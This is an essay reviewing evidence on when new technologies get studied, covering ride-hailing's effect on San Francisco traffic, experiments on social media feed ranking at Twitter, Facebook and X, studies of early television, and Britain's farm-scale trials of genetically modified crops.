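Chicago publishes records of individual trips, with fares rounded to the nearest $2.50 and times to the nearest 15 minutes. Hall used 87 million of these records from 2024 to estimate that a typical ride costs $7.53 plus $1.40 a mile. Nobody could make the same estimate for Lyft from California's 2020 reports, because the public versions left out Lyft's mileage.

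### San Francisco with and without ride-hailing

San Francisco's planners asked Uber, Lyft and the state commission for trip data and got none, according to *Profiling Transport Network Company Activity using Big Data*. They turned to researchers at Northeastern University, who had worked out how to collect such data through the companies' apps.

The apps show customers where the nearest free cars are. For six weeks in autumn 2016, the researchers recorded the positions of those cars every five seconds, collecting about 12 terabytes of data. A car disappears from the app when its driver accepts a ride and reappears when the passenger gets out, so the researchers could infer a trip between the two points. They removed duplicates because many drivers worked for both companies.

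SFCTA (2017) released the first results on 13 June 2017, the same month the Texas institute counted 48 states with ride-hailing laws. The San Francisco planners estimated 170,000 ride-hailing trips a day in the city. Erhardt, Roy and colleagues (2019) then used the data to estimate the effect on traffic in *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?*

Researchers compared traffic in San Francisco in 2010, when there was almost no ride-hailing, with traffic in 2016. It had become much worse, but the city had also grown from 805,000 to 876,000 people and from 545,000 to 703,000 jobs. To separate the effect of ride-hailing from that of growth, they had to estimate what traffic would have been in 2016 with the same growth but no Uber or Lyft.

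The researchers used the city's existing traffic model to estimate what traffic would have been in 2016 if ride-hailing had never arrived. The model simulates a typical weekday for about 7.5 million people in the Bay Area, including where they go, when, and whether they drive, walk or take a bus. The planners had calibrated it to 2010, so it took no account of ride-hailing even when the researchers entered the population, jobs, roads and bus routes of 2016.

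The study then took these steps:

1. It divided the main roads into segments averaging 0.3 miles and the day into five periods. For each combination, about 7,000 in all, it took measured speeds in 2010 and 2016 from a company that collects GPS data.
2. It converted each speed into the amount of traffic that would normally cause it. Speed falls faster as a road fills up, so the researchers could not simply add up changes in speed.
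3. It estimated how much of the change in traffic on each segment went with the model's predicted growth, how much with the number of ride-hailing cars, and how much with passengers getting in and out.
4. It set the ride-hailing terms to zero and recalculated traffic for the whole network.

Each ride-hailing car on a road added about 0.69 cars to the traffic. The figure would have been zero if ride-hailing had only replaced other car trips, and one if it had replaced none. A pickup or drop-off on a major road also disrupted the kerb lane for about 145 seconds. Passengers took only about a minute to get in or out, but traffic needed time to recover.

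The time drivers lost to congestion on weekdays rose by 62% between 2010 and 2016, compared with 22% in the model without ride-hailing. Average speed fell by 13%, compared with 4% in that model.

By these figures, ride-hailing caused about 64% of the extra delay. A year earlier, SFCTA's *TNCs and Congestion* (2018) had put its share at 51% for the same city and years. The gap suggests how much the estimate depends on the modelling, though ride-hailing is the biggest single cause in both analyses.

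The comparison could still be wrong if something else changed on the same streets at the same hours. Uber's representatives suggested delivery vans and tourists as other possible causes. Erhardt and colleagues calculated that extra tourists would add at most 1% to trips within the city. They had no data to test the effect of deliveries, and online shopping grew in those years. Some of the researchers also worked for the city's planning agency, which wanted more data from the companies. But the researchers published their processed data for others to use, while outsiders could not get the data behind Uber's early studies.

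The study also shows the difference between a late study and a missing baseline. The speed company had archived its records since 2010, and the traffic model already existed, so six years later the researchers could reconstruct conditions before ride-hailing. But they could not reconstruct how ride-hailing had spread, because nobody had recorded the apps in earlier years and the commission would not release its reports. *TNC Data Applications in San Francisco* (Cooper, 2025), a June 2025 slide briefing for California legislators, still used congestion estimates from the 2016 data.

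### Would earlier study have settled anything?

Ride-hailing reached cities at different times, and researchers have made heavy use of this to study its effects. For *VancUber*, Cairncross, Hall and Palsson (2024) screened 2,597 articles and found 56 that estimated ride-hailing's effect on public transport, congestion or road deaths. Only three of the ride-hailing studies in their reference list are dated 2017 or earlier.

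Estimates of the effect on public transport ridership range from a fall of 38.9% to a rise of 146%. The median is almost exactly zero, and the median for travel times is roughly zero. When Cairncross and colleagues gave more weight to the more precise studies, ridership fell by 1.7% on average, travel times by 0.9% and road deaths by 5.4%, but they could not distinguish any of these from no effect. They found no sign that journals had suppressed unremarkable results.

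Ride-hailing could have affected San Francisco even if its average effect was near zero. Its use varies widely by place. It made up 0.4% of all trips in the United States in 2022, but 15% of vehicle trips within San Francisco in 2016. A measure for a whole metropolitan area can easily miss heavy traffic in its centre. Opposite effects can also cancel out. Cairncross and colleagues found statistically significant changes in both bus travel, which fell by about 4%, and rail travel, which rose by about 2%, presumably because people take a car to the station and skip the bus. *Does Uber reduce public transit ridership?* (Grant and Sturgeon, 2024) reports long-term losses of more than 10% a year in transit ridership in the San Francisco Bay Area.

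Many studies recorded only the date when Uber entered a city, because that was all their authors could find out. A 2016 study of this kind concluded that Uber reduced congestion. Erhardt and colleagues object that this before-and-after approach ignores how many rides people took and where. Research on road deaths has the same problem. *The Cost of Convenience* found about 3% more deaths after ride-hailing arrived. Anderson and Davis, whose 2023 study Hall reviews, used Uber's monthly data on activity in individual neighbourhoods and found 5.2% fewer deaths where the services operated.

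Researchers were short of comparison cities, and better data on rides would not have solved that. In 22 months, Uber or Lyft brought its most popular service to all but four of the 50 biggest metropolitan areas in the US and Canada. By 2015, researchers who wanted places without such a service had to compare New York and Los Angeles with towns such as Iowa City. Cairncross and colleagues found that estimates of long-run effects are more extreme than other estimates, and they suspect that these poor comparisons are the reason.

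Vancouver was an exception. In 2012 the provincial regulator told Uber to charge at least $75 a ride, and the company stayed out until January 2020. The regulator acted to protect taxi owners, not in response to traffic, so Uber's absence makes a good natural experiment.

Cairncross and colleagues built a "synthetic" Vancouver, a weighted average of cities that had followed the same trend as Vancouver before 2013 and then got ride-hailing. They estimated that ride-hailing would have changed Vancouver's public transport ridership by between −1.3% and +4.1%, a fairly informative range. The range for congestion was −6.1% to +20.7%. Erhardt and colleagues estimated that ride-hailing made driving a mile in San Francisco take about 10% longer. If the two measures are comparable, the Vancouver result is consistent with both an effect of that size and no effect. The range for road deaths was too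 wide to be useful.

The ban gave researchers a control city, but it also left Vancouver residents without a service that many of them wanted. The city had 9.4 taxis per 10,000 people when Toronto had 18, and access to a taxi licence sold for 800,000 Canadian dollars.

Earlier study would probably not have settled what ride-hailing does to cities in general, because its effects vary by city and there were soon no comparison cities left. A study from 2014 would also have missed slow effects. Hall expects people to take three to five years to change how many cars they own, and land use to take decades to adjust.

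But early access to trip data would have settled simpler questions that local officials needed answered, such as how many ride-hailing cars were on the road, and where and when. Without it, these facts arrived years late. The University of California survey of 2014 to 2016 shows the limits of asking people instead. It sampled the general population, which was better than earlier surveys of users who had volunteered. Streetsblog USA's *Uber and Lyft Are Cannibalizing Transit in Major American Cities* (2017) reported it as strong evidence of more car traffic, but the survey itself concluded that the net change in driving was unknown.

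It is less clear that better evidence would have changed the laws. Most states were not asking about congestion, and Uber could call on millions of riders for political support. New York is the most encouraging case for people who want early evidence. It kept its power to regulate, collected the data and in 2018 adopted a cap on the number of cars, three years after the mayor had given up on one. The data may not have caused the cap, since the number of cars had also grown a great deal.

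New York's cap also suggests that not everything had settled by June 2017. Lehe and colleagues, whom Hall cites, counted 51 taxes on ride-hailing across the United States. San Francisco's voters approved one in 2019, after the planners published their congestion findings. Several states and cities have since set minimum driver pay. But California's cities still had no power to regulate the companies when SFCTA reported in 2023. Ride-hailing rules became harder to change in some places and on some subjects, while reform remained possible elsewhere.

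### Driverless ride-hailing

Hall argues that driverless cars have made good rules for ride-hailing urgent. Waymo, the largest American operator, provided 700,000 driverless rides in 2023 and more than 4 million in 2024. By May 2025 it was providing over 250,000 a week in four cities and planned to operate in 17 by the end of 2026.

A Waymo ride still cost 31–41% more than a comparable Uber or Lyft ride. Hall argues that if the price falls a lot, ride-hailing could grow well beyond 0.4% of trips, and the policy problems it already poses would grow too. The existing rules would then govern a much larger industry, and "path dependence and entrenched interests" would make them harder to reform.

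Hall asserts this claim about entrenchment more than he demonstrates it. The claim also depends on companies running driverless cars as taxis. If families buy their own, ride-hailing law will matter much less. The taxes and pay rules that governments added after 2017 suggest that late reform is often possible.

California's data rules are better evidence for Hall's side. In 2013, when the industry was tiny, the commission decided to keep companies' reports confidential. It took seven years to reverse that decision, and three years after that, San Francisco's planners still had not received Lyft's full public report. By then the companies had lawyers, established practices and a lot to protect.

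Hall's own review also lists the best design of a tax, the effect of minimum pay and the long-run effect on cities as open questions, so no one could tell a legislature much about the right rules. Legislators who act now will have to guess at much of this, and they would do well to require usable trip data first and keep the other rules easy to revise.

The comparison is easier to set up this time. Even if Waymo met its plan for 17 cities, most large American cities would still not have it, so planners there could measure traffic and bus use before it arrives. They would also need to know how many driverless rides people take. California's commission is writing the rules for driverless services in the same proceedings as its rules for Uber and Lyft. It routinely publishes the driverless companies' quarterly reports, but in 2023 SFCTA found them heavily redacted too.

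## What could early and late experiments on feed ranking show?

A social media company decides which version of its product each user sees, so it can withhold a new feature from a random selection of users, whereas nobody could have kept Uber out of a random selection of American cities.

Social media feeds used to be lists of posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. Facebook began to replace this chronological feed in the late 2000s, and Twitter did so in 2016. Their feed-ranking algorithms predict how a user will react to each post and put the most promising posts at the top. In April 2023 Twitter's algorithm made ten such predictions, including whether the user would reply or linger on the post for two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). Twitter's ranked feed also includes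 posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

Critics suspect that feed ranking spreads hostility and shifts people's politics. Researchers have tested this by studying people whose feeds Twitter left unranked from the start, by taking ranking away from people who were used to it, and by switching it on for people who had opted out.

### Twitter's holdout group

When Twitter introduced ranking, it left a random 1% of its users worldwide on the chronological feed as a holdout group. Four years later, the group still contained nearly 2 million daily active accounts, and their owners had never had a ranked feed. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared them with a sample of the other users. Most of the researchers worked for Twitter.

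They measured how much ranking widened the audience for a set of tweets, such as all those by one party's legislators:

amplification = (share of ranked users who saw any of the tweets ÷ share of holdout users who did) − 1

If 10% of holdout users and 15% of users with ranked feeds see a tweet from a party on a given day, the party's amplification is 50%. A tweet counted as seen if half of it stayed on the screen for half a second.

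The team applied this to 3,634 legislators' accounts in seven countries, using tweets from April to August 2020. In six of the countries, ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. In the seventh, Germany, the difference was not statistically significant. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives, so ranking multiplied the Liberals' audience by 1.43 and the Conservatives' by 2.67. In Britain the figures were 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives.

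When the researchers calculated amplification for each politician separately, they found no association with party. This is compatible with the result for whole parties, because politicians in the same party may reach the same people. Suppose two colleagues each reach the same 100 people on chronological feeds, and ranking doubles each one's audience to 200. If both now reach the same 200 people, the party's audience has doubled. If they reach entirely different people, it has quadrupled to 400. The study therefore shows that ranking widened the combined audience of right-wing parties, but it doesn't show that the algorithm favoured individual conservative politicians. In a statement on the study, Twitter said that it had identified what was happening and that establishing why would be much harder.

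Ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones. For American news outlets, the result depended on whose left-right ratings were used. With one set of ratings, ranking amplified partisan sources on both sides more than centrist ones, and with another it amplified the partisan left relatively little.

The holdout group was chosen at random, so its members had not selected the old feed themselves. But the comparison was still open to spillovers, because holdout users followed people with ranked feeds and saw what those people shared. Huszár and colleagues expect this to make the two groups look more alike, so their figures probably understate the effect of ranking. Politicians and journalists were also writing for an audience that mostly had ranked feeds, and a 1% holdout group cannot show what they would have written otherwise.

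A second problem, according to the researchers, is that Twitter had used the differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the system they were testing kept changing, partly because of the test.

Milli and colleagues mention that in Twitter's own randomised experiments, people spent longer on the site with a ranked feed. Someone who scrolls for longer will see more tweets from every party, which could also explain part of the amplification that nearly all parties received. The differences between parties are harder to explain this way.

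Because Twitter left some users' feeds unranked in 2016, researchers could choose in 2020 what to study. They measured what people saw but not what they thought. A political survey of users with and without ranking would have compared people who had four years of it with similar people who had none. Researchers outside the company could not arrange that comparison.

### Switching ranking off at Facebook and Instagram

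By 2020, ranked feeds had been normal on Facebook for about a decade. That autumn, academics and Meta employees randomly assigned consenting Facebook and Instagram users to either a chronological feed or the usual ranked one for three months. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reported the results.

The team's press release, reproduced in Scimex's *Facebook and Instagram 'echo chambers' may not be driving our political polarisation*, sets out the terms of the partnership. Meta paid for the research and could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. It could not block findings, and the lead academics had the final say over the text.

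People with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the platforms than people with ranked feeds. On Facebook, the chronological feed raised the share of political posts by 15% and the share of posts from untrustworthy sources from 2.6% to about 4.4%. Uncivil posts fell by 43%.

The researchers found no significant difference in users' political knowledge, views on issues or affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Other experiments in the same project had similar results. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers cut the posts that 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third and detected no change in any of eight measures of attitudes.

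Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, took the studies as showing little evidence that social media causes harmful polarisation. Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side, were more careful. They said changing the algorithm for a few months was unlikely to change people's attitudes, but they did not know why. Three months might have been too short, people might also have been getting news elsewhere, or the platforms might have been around so long that any effect had already happened.

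The new feed also changed several things at once. People saw less incivility, which might calm them, and more untrustworthy content, which might do the opposite. The experiment could therefore find no overall effect even if each change had one.

### The dispute over Meta's emergency changes

The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, a period that included the presidential election on 3 November. Around the election, Meta made 63 temporary changes to Facebook's ranking, known as "break-glass" measures, to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Some reduced the visibility of untrustworthy news. The 2023 paper did not mention these measures.

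Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that the emergency measures had changed the experiment's control group partway through. In a separate Meta dataset that counts views of news links, untrustworthy sources' share of views fell by about 24% after the election and did not recover until the following March. Guess and colleagues had found 41% less untrustworthy content on the ranked feed than on the chronological one, and Bagchi and colleagues argue that the emergency measures may account for a good part of that gap.

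It is unclear how much the emergency measures affected the experiment's results. The two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently, and the measures were in place for only part of the experiment. A wave of election rumours may also have hidden some of the effect. The public still does not know when most of the 63 changes began or what each one did.

*Science* published the criticism along with an editorial by its editors, Thorp and Vinson, *Context matters in social media* (2024). The researchers who ran the 2023 study stand by their results and say they urged caution from the start, according to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (2024).

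The criticism most weakens the claim that ranking protects people from misinformation, because the ranked feed in the experiment was not Facebook's ordinary one for more than half of the study period. It weakens the finding on attitudes less. Bagchi and colleagues did not measure attitudes, and the chronological feed did not change them even though it greatly changed what people saw. Still, nobody knows what a comparison with Facebook's usual ranking would have shown.

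In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) make a related complaint about the statistical thresholds used in different studies involving Meta. In internal research on benefits to well-being, the company accepted a 10% chance of a false alarm. In the election project, the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested, which is stricter. One experiment in that project paid people to leave the platform, and votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6%. The probability of a difference that large arising by chance was 1.5% before the correction and 7.6% after it, so the researchers did not count it as significant.

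The correction is good practice when a study has many outcomes, and the academics had fixed their analysis plan in advance. The objection is to applying a more lenient standard to benefits than to harms. A reader who looks only at which results were significant will get too favorable a picture of the company's products.

### Switching ranking on at X

By 2023 Elon Musk owned Twitter, which he renamed X that July. Users could choose between a ranked "For you" feed, the default, and a chronological "Following" feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*.

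The researchers recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov. Of the 4,965 who finished, 76% had been using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, so some users of each original feed had to switch and others did not. This let the researchers measure the effect of switching ranking on for people who had been on the chronological feed, and of switching it off for the rest.

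Switching on feed ranking moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). They became more likely to prioritise issues such as immigration and crime, to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable and to think badly of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The change came mostly from Republicans and independents. Party identification and affective polarisation did not change.

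Switching ranking off had no detectable effect on any of these views. This half of the experiment had about three times as many people as the other half, so a small sample can't explain the result. Judging by the published estimate and its significance level, this half would have detected a shift back of more than about 0.03 standard deviations.

The raw averages at the end of the seven weeks are informative:

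| Outcome | Stayed on chronological | Chronological to ranked | Stayed on ranked | Ranked to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with Republicans' policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Think Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Unfavourable to Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

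People who switched to the ranked feed ended up with roughly the same views as people who had been on it all along, and people who left it kept those views.

Gauthier and colleagues think this happened because of the accounts people follow. Compared with the chronological feed, X's algorithm showed users about 20% more conservative posts and 58% fewer posts from news organisations. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists. Posts from followed accounts also appear in the chronological feed, so turning ranking off doesn't remove them. The researchers found that newly switched users' chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

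This would explain why Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on political attitudes at Facebook. It also fits a 2018 experiment in which people who left Facebook became less polarised, because leaving cut them off from the accounts they followed as well as from the ranking. But the 2020 and 2023 experiments differed in many other ways, including the platform and its owner. And turning off ranking changed what people saw on Facebook a lot, so the accounts they followed could not have kept their feeds the same.

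The evidence on followed accounts is also thinner than the evidence on opinions. Only 2,387 participants let the researchers see whom they followed, and fewer than 600 of those had started on the chronological feed. The rise from 8.0% to 11.7% in the table comes to about ten people.

### Did the X experiment compare like with like?

The two halves of the experiment measured different groups of people, because users on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default. On average, these users were slightly older, more often white and more often college-educated, and they used X more for serious news. They may also react more strongly to a ranked feed. In that case, the difference between the effects of switching it on and switching it off would not be evidence of lasting effects.

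Gauthier and colleagues tested in two ways whether differences between the two groups of users explained the asymmetry. They reweighted each group to match the other on the characteristics they had measured, and the results held. They also used those characteristics to predict who would have chosen the chronological feed. People who resembled chronological users but used the other feed did not respond as chronological users did. This suggests that measured characteristics such as age and education don't explain the asymmetry. The tests can't rule out an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, which they say might affect both the choice of feed and the reaction to it.

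Their conclusion that "initial" exposure to the algorithm has lasting effects needs some care. Twitter had ranked feeds by default since 2016, so many people who were on the chronological feed in 2023 had probably tried ranking and rejected it before the experiment put them back on the ranked feed. Celia Díaz Catalán, an outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), notes that the experiment gives no information about people new to the platform.

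The researchers did not observe anyone switch to ranking and then back. They saw some people switch to ranking and others switch away from it, and inferred that the first group would have kept their new views after switching back. A longer experiment could test this by turning ranking on for seven weeks and then off again for half of those people. Lasting effects are probably still the best explanation, since they fit the views of all four groups so well. But this inference compares two different populations, whereas Twitter assigned its old holdout group at random before users could choose a feed.

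### Changing the ranking

Researchers who come too late to study the arrival of ranking can still study a new kind of ranking, because nobody has used it yet. Piccardi and colleagues did this on X with a browser extension that reordered posts on the user's own computer. It identified political posts that expressed attitudes such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and moved them up or down the feed. *Science* published the experiment in 2025, after an earlier version, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024).

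After ten days, people's feelings about the other party had shifted by about 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Democrats and Republicans responded similarly, according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*. So the feed could affect polarisation even in long-time users, although the Facebook experiment and both halves of the X experiment had found no change in polarisation. Piccardi and colleagues changed one ingredient of the feed, whereas switching to chronological order changes all of them.

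In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X and tested five alternative rankings, some of which added news or posts likely to appeal to both parties. Their experiment had 9,386 participants and lasted six months, through the 2024 presidential election. Affective polarisation fell by 0.03 standard deviations on average. The gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees, roughly as much as it has grown every two and a half years in recent decades. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for political violence, and participants reported slightly fewer good experiences online.

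By the usual formula, a simple trial would need about 17,000 people in each group to reliably detect an effect as small as 0.03 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues needed fewer because they could compare changes from a baseline survey. Their experiment ran only on desktop computers, and many people dropped out: 17,095 installed the extension, and the last survey got 3,739 responses. They expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, since people who post would then have a reason to write differently. That is plausible, but they couldn't test it with an extension on a few thousand computers.

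Experiments with browser extensions can show what would happen if a company changed its ranking now, but not how much the existing ranking has changed people since 2016.

### Comparing feeds without comparing people

Researchers can learn which posts an algorithm favours without a control group, by collecting the ranked and chronological feeds for the same user at the same moment. Milli and colleagues did this for 806 Twitter users in February 2023. Posts in the ranked feed were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations and more hostile to the other party by 0.24. Users felt worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked feed's political posts, and they did not say they preferred those posts to the ones in the chronological feed.

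*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) again compared the ranked and chronological feeds on X. The ranked feed showed left-leaning users 22% more right-leaning content than the chronological one, and right-leaning users 17% less left-leaning content. Studies of 2020, 2023 and 2026 therefore all found that ranking on the platform tilted to the right, both before and after Musk bought it, although they measured the tilt in different ways.

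Researchers can still run this kind of audit after a technology has spread, but the baseline may have changed. If Gauthier and colleagues are right, ranking influences whom people follow, so it also changes the chronological feed, which consists of posts from those people. A researcher who compares the two feeds in 2026 would then be using a baseline that ranking has already altered, and would find too small a difference.

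The timing of an experiment can also affect its results regardless of how far ranking has spread. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates month by month how a chronological feed would change engagement (how much users react to posts). By these estimates, the feed lowers engagement on average but raises it in about a third of the months, so an experiment that lasts a few weeks might find either effect.

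### Who can run these experiments

Twitter's holdout study needed the company's data, and the Facebook experiment needed Meta's consent. Michael Wagner, whom Courthouse News describes as the independent rapporteur on the Meta project, titled his published assessment of it "Independence by permission". Companies can also keep the results of their experiments to themselves. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues note that technology firms bind their scientists with non-disclosure agreements and require approval before publication, so outsiders don't know how much of what the firms have learned is public.

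Gauthier and colleagues avoided asking for permission, but as a result they had a smaller sample and had to take most participants' word that they had stayed on the assigned feed. They could run the experiment only because X happened to offer both feeds.

Meanwhile the companies made independent research harder. In 2021 Twitter said it was finalising a partnership that would let outsiders reproduce studies like the one on its holdout group. In February 2023, under Musk, it announced that it would end free access to the interface researchers had used to collect tweets. Milli and colleagues used that interface the same month. Reddit restricted access too, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool journalists and researchers used to track which public posts were spreading on Facebook and Instagram.

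Bagchi and colleagues could check the 2020 experiment because Meta had released data on news links. In 2024 they reported that Facebook had not updated that dataset since 2022, so nobody could use it to repeat the check for the next presidential election.

European law pushes the other way. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. It has two routes:

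- Researchers can ask a platform directly for data that is already public, such as posts and their view counts, if they are independent of commercial interests and will use it to study systemic risks in the EU.
- For data that is not public, they apply to a national regulator, which vets the project and the security of the data and then sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, for example to protect trade secrets.

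The second route opened on 29 October 2025, when the European Commission's detailed rules took effect. The rules list the results of companies' own tests of new features among the data researchers may request, so a researcher could in principle ask for the results of a holdout study that a company never published. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

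Access to records would have helped with the dispute over Meta's emergency changes, which was about what the company had done and when. It helps less with the question Gauthier and colleagues were trying to answer, because Article 40 lets researchers request data that a platform has but doesn't require the platform to keep a random group of users off its next algorithm.

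## Which technologies were studied before they spread, and how?

Twitter created its holdout group on purpose. Researchers studying other technologies have had control groups because a regulator ran into an engineering problem, an industry agreed to wait, doctors drew lots for a scarce drug, or a law allowed the technology only in certain towns.

### Television and Facebook

British television spread outwards from the big cities as the BBC built transmitters. In 1955, when roughly a third of households had a set, the psychologist Hilde Himmelweit and two colleagues studied 1,854 children in London, Portsmouth, Sunderland and Bristol. They matched each child who had a television at home with one who had none, by age, sex, intelligence and social class. *Television and the Child* (Himmelweit, Oppenheim and Vince, 1958) reported that viewers watched for about two hours a day, mostly in place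 of radio, cinema and comics, and were no more aggressive than the children without a television.

Matching children with and without television could not show whether television had changed them or whether they already differed because certain kinds of families bought sets first. The team therefore tested children in Norwich before the local transmitter opened, when hardly any families had a set, and again a year later, when some did. This baseline let them discount differences that existed before the children had television. But the study would have missed much of any effect on the town as a whole, because a year is short and the children without sets had classmates who watched.

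In 1973 the Canadian psychologist Tannis MacBeth Williams learned that a small town in British Columbia, in a valley that blocked the signal, was about to get television. Her team called it Notel and compared it with two similar towns, Unitel, which already had one channel, and Multitel, which had four. They studied all three towns just before Notel's reception began and again two years later.

Williams's book *The Impact of Television* (1986) reports that physical aggression in the playground rose by 160% among Notel's children but did not change significantly in the other towns. Notel's children had been better at thinking up uses for everyday objects, but they lost this advantage after two years of television. Adults took less part in community activities.

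These are big effects, but the aggression result comes from 45 children across the three towns. Only Notel gained television, so anything else that happened there in those two years could have contributed. Its people were also less new to television than Norwich's, since by 1973 nearly everyone around them had it and many must have watched it elsewhere.

A technical fault gave American researchers a much larger natural experiment. In September 1948 the Federal Communications Commission stopped issuing television licences because stations in neighbouring markets were interfering with one another, and it took until April 1952 to redesign the system. Existing stations stayed on air, so people in some cities watched television for years before people in others could.

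Hennigan, Heath and colleagues (1984), in *Impact of the Introduction of Television on Crime in the United States*, studied crime using the delay in television's arrival in some places. They compared places that got television early with places that didn't have it yet, then checked whether the same change in crime followed when the late places got it. A national crime wave would hit both groups at once, so it could not easily produce the same rise twice, years apart. Larceny, which is theft without force or break-in, rose in all four of their tests. They found no consistent rise in violent crime, but they looked only at serious violence such as murder and aggravated assault and could not rule out an effect on milder kinds.

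Gentzkow (2006), in *Television and Voter Turnout*, studied the spread of television half a century later. He combined station opening dates from a yearbook that advertisers used with election returns from 3,081 counties. Cities that got television early were bigger and richer than those that got it late, so he couldn't simply compare cities. But station signals also reached the small rural counties around them, which he could compare with similar counties that did not have television yet.

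Television cut turnout in midterm elections by about 2% per decade in an average county. Gentzkow estimates that it accounts for half of the fall in midterm turnout since the 1950s. His estimate for presidential elections is about a quarter, but he could not distinguish that effect from zero. People with television read fewer newspapers and listened to less radio. In a survey of 1,899 voters in 1952, the year the freeze ended, those in counties with television were less able to name the candidates for Congress.

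His result applies to American television of the 1950s, which carried little local politics. In Norway, television slightly raised turnout when a public broadcaster introduced it in the 1960s and 1970s. Researchers could not have used one country's experience to predict television's effects in another without knowing what would be broadcast there.

Facebook also spread in stages, opening at Harvard in February 2004 and admitting other colleges in batches until late 2005. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, found the dates for 775 colleges in archived copies of Facebook's front page. They matched these to more than 430,000 responses to a health survey that American colleges had run since 2000. Because selective colleges got Facebook first, the researchers compared changes in students' mental health rather than its level. Mental health worsened by 0.085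 standard deviations after Facebook arrived, about a fifth of the usual estimate for losing a job.

The estimate includes spillovers to students who never joined, because a whole campus got Facebook at once. Colleges with and without Facebook could be compared for only about a year and a half, until the last batch of colleges joined. Facebook was then a set of profiles that students looked up on a computer. It had no news feed until September 2006, so the study did not measure the effects of feed ranking.

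Gentzkow and the Facebook team could study a technology's effects after it had spread, because old records showed when it arrived in each place and what happened there. But with this method, researchers can only study what the records cover. Himmelweit's team asked children which programmes frightened them, which nobody could learn from an archive of station licences or votes. The two later studies also came too late to inform early decisions about the technologies. The commission had finished planning where American television stations would go more than fifty years before Gentzkow published.

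### Genetically modified crops in Britain

In the late 1990s, seed companies wanted to sell British farmers beet, maize and oilseed rape genetically modified to survive a broad-spectrum herbicide. Farmers could then spray a whole field and kill every plant except the crop. Conservationists worried that removing so many weeds would harm wildlife, because insects live on the weeds and birds eat the insects and the weed seeds.

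The industry agreed with the government not to grow genetically modified crops commercially until a study had finished. Researchers then ran the Farm Scale Evaluations, mostly between 2000 and 2002. They used about 60 fields for each crop, a number chosen so that they could reliably detect a 50% difference in most kinds of wildlife. Each farmer split a field in two, and the modified variety was assigned to one half at random. Both halves had the same soil, weather and farmer, which removed most of the differences that affect comparisons between farms.

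The table gives the main results for weeds, from Heard and colleagues (2003) for the three spring crops and Bohan and colleagues (2005) for winter rape.

| Crop | Modified half compared with the conventional half | Government's position, March 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Beet | Weeds shed between a third and a sixth as much seed | Against growing it |
| Spring oilseed rape | Weeds shed between a third and a sixth as much seed | Against growing it |
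| Maize | 82% more weed growth late in the season, 87% more weed seed | For, with conditions |
| Winter oilseed rape | A third as much seed from broad-leaved weeds, almost five times as much from grasses | Results not out until 2005 |

The insects mostly followed the weeds. Butterflies, for example, were scarcer in the modified beet and spring rape.

Maize gave the opposite result because most farmers sprayed the conventional half with atrazine or a related herbicide, which kills weeds very thoroughly. The European Union decided to withdraw atrazine just as the results came out in October 2003, so the comparison would soon be out of date. Perry and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Nature* in 2004 and concluded that the advantage of modified maize would shrink by about a third without these herbicides.

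In March 2004 the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, accepted genetically modified maize on condition that farmers managed it as they had in the trials and that the company, Bayer, kept monitoring it. Weeks later Bayer withdrew the variety, saying the conditions would make it uneconomic.

Britain's evaluations of genetically modified crops were among the best-timed studies on record. The researchers had a control group, the results came before the decision, and the minister followed them for each crop. The evaluations cost the public £5 million to £6 million. Firms lost about five years of sales, but they were probably not giving up much because British supermarkets had taken modified food off their shelves by then. An industry with eager customers would have been harder to persuade to wait.

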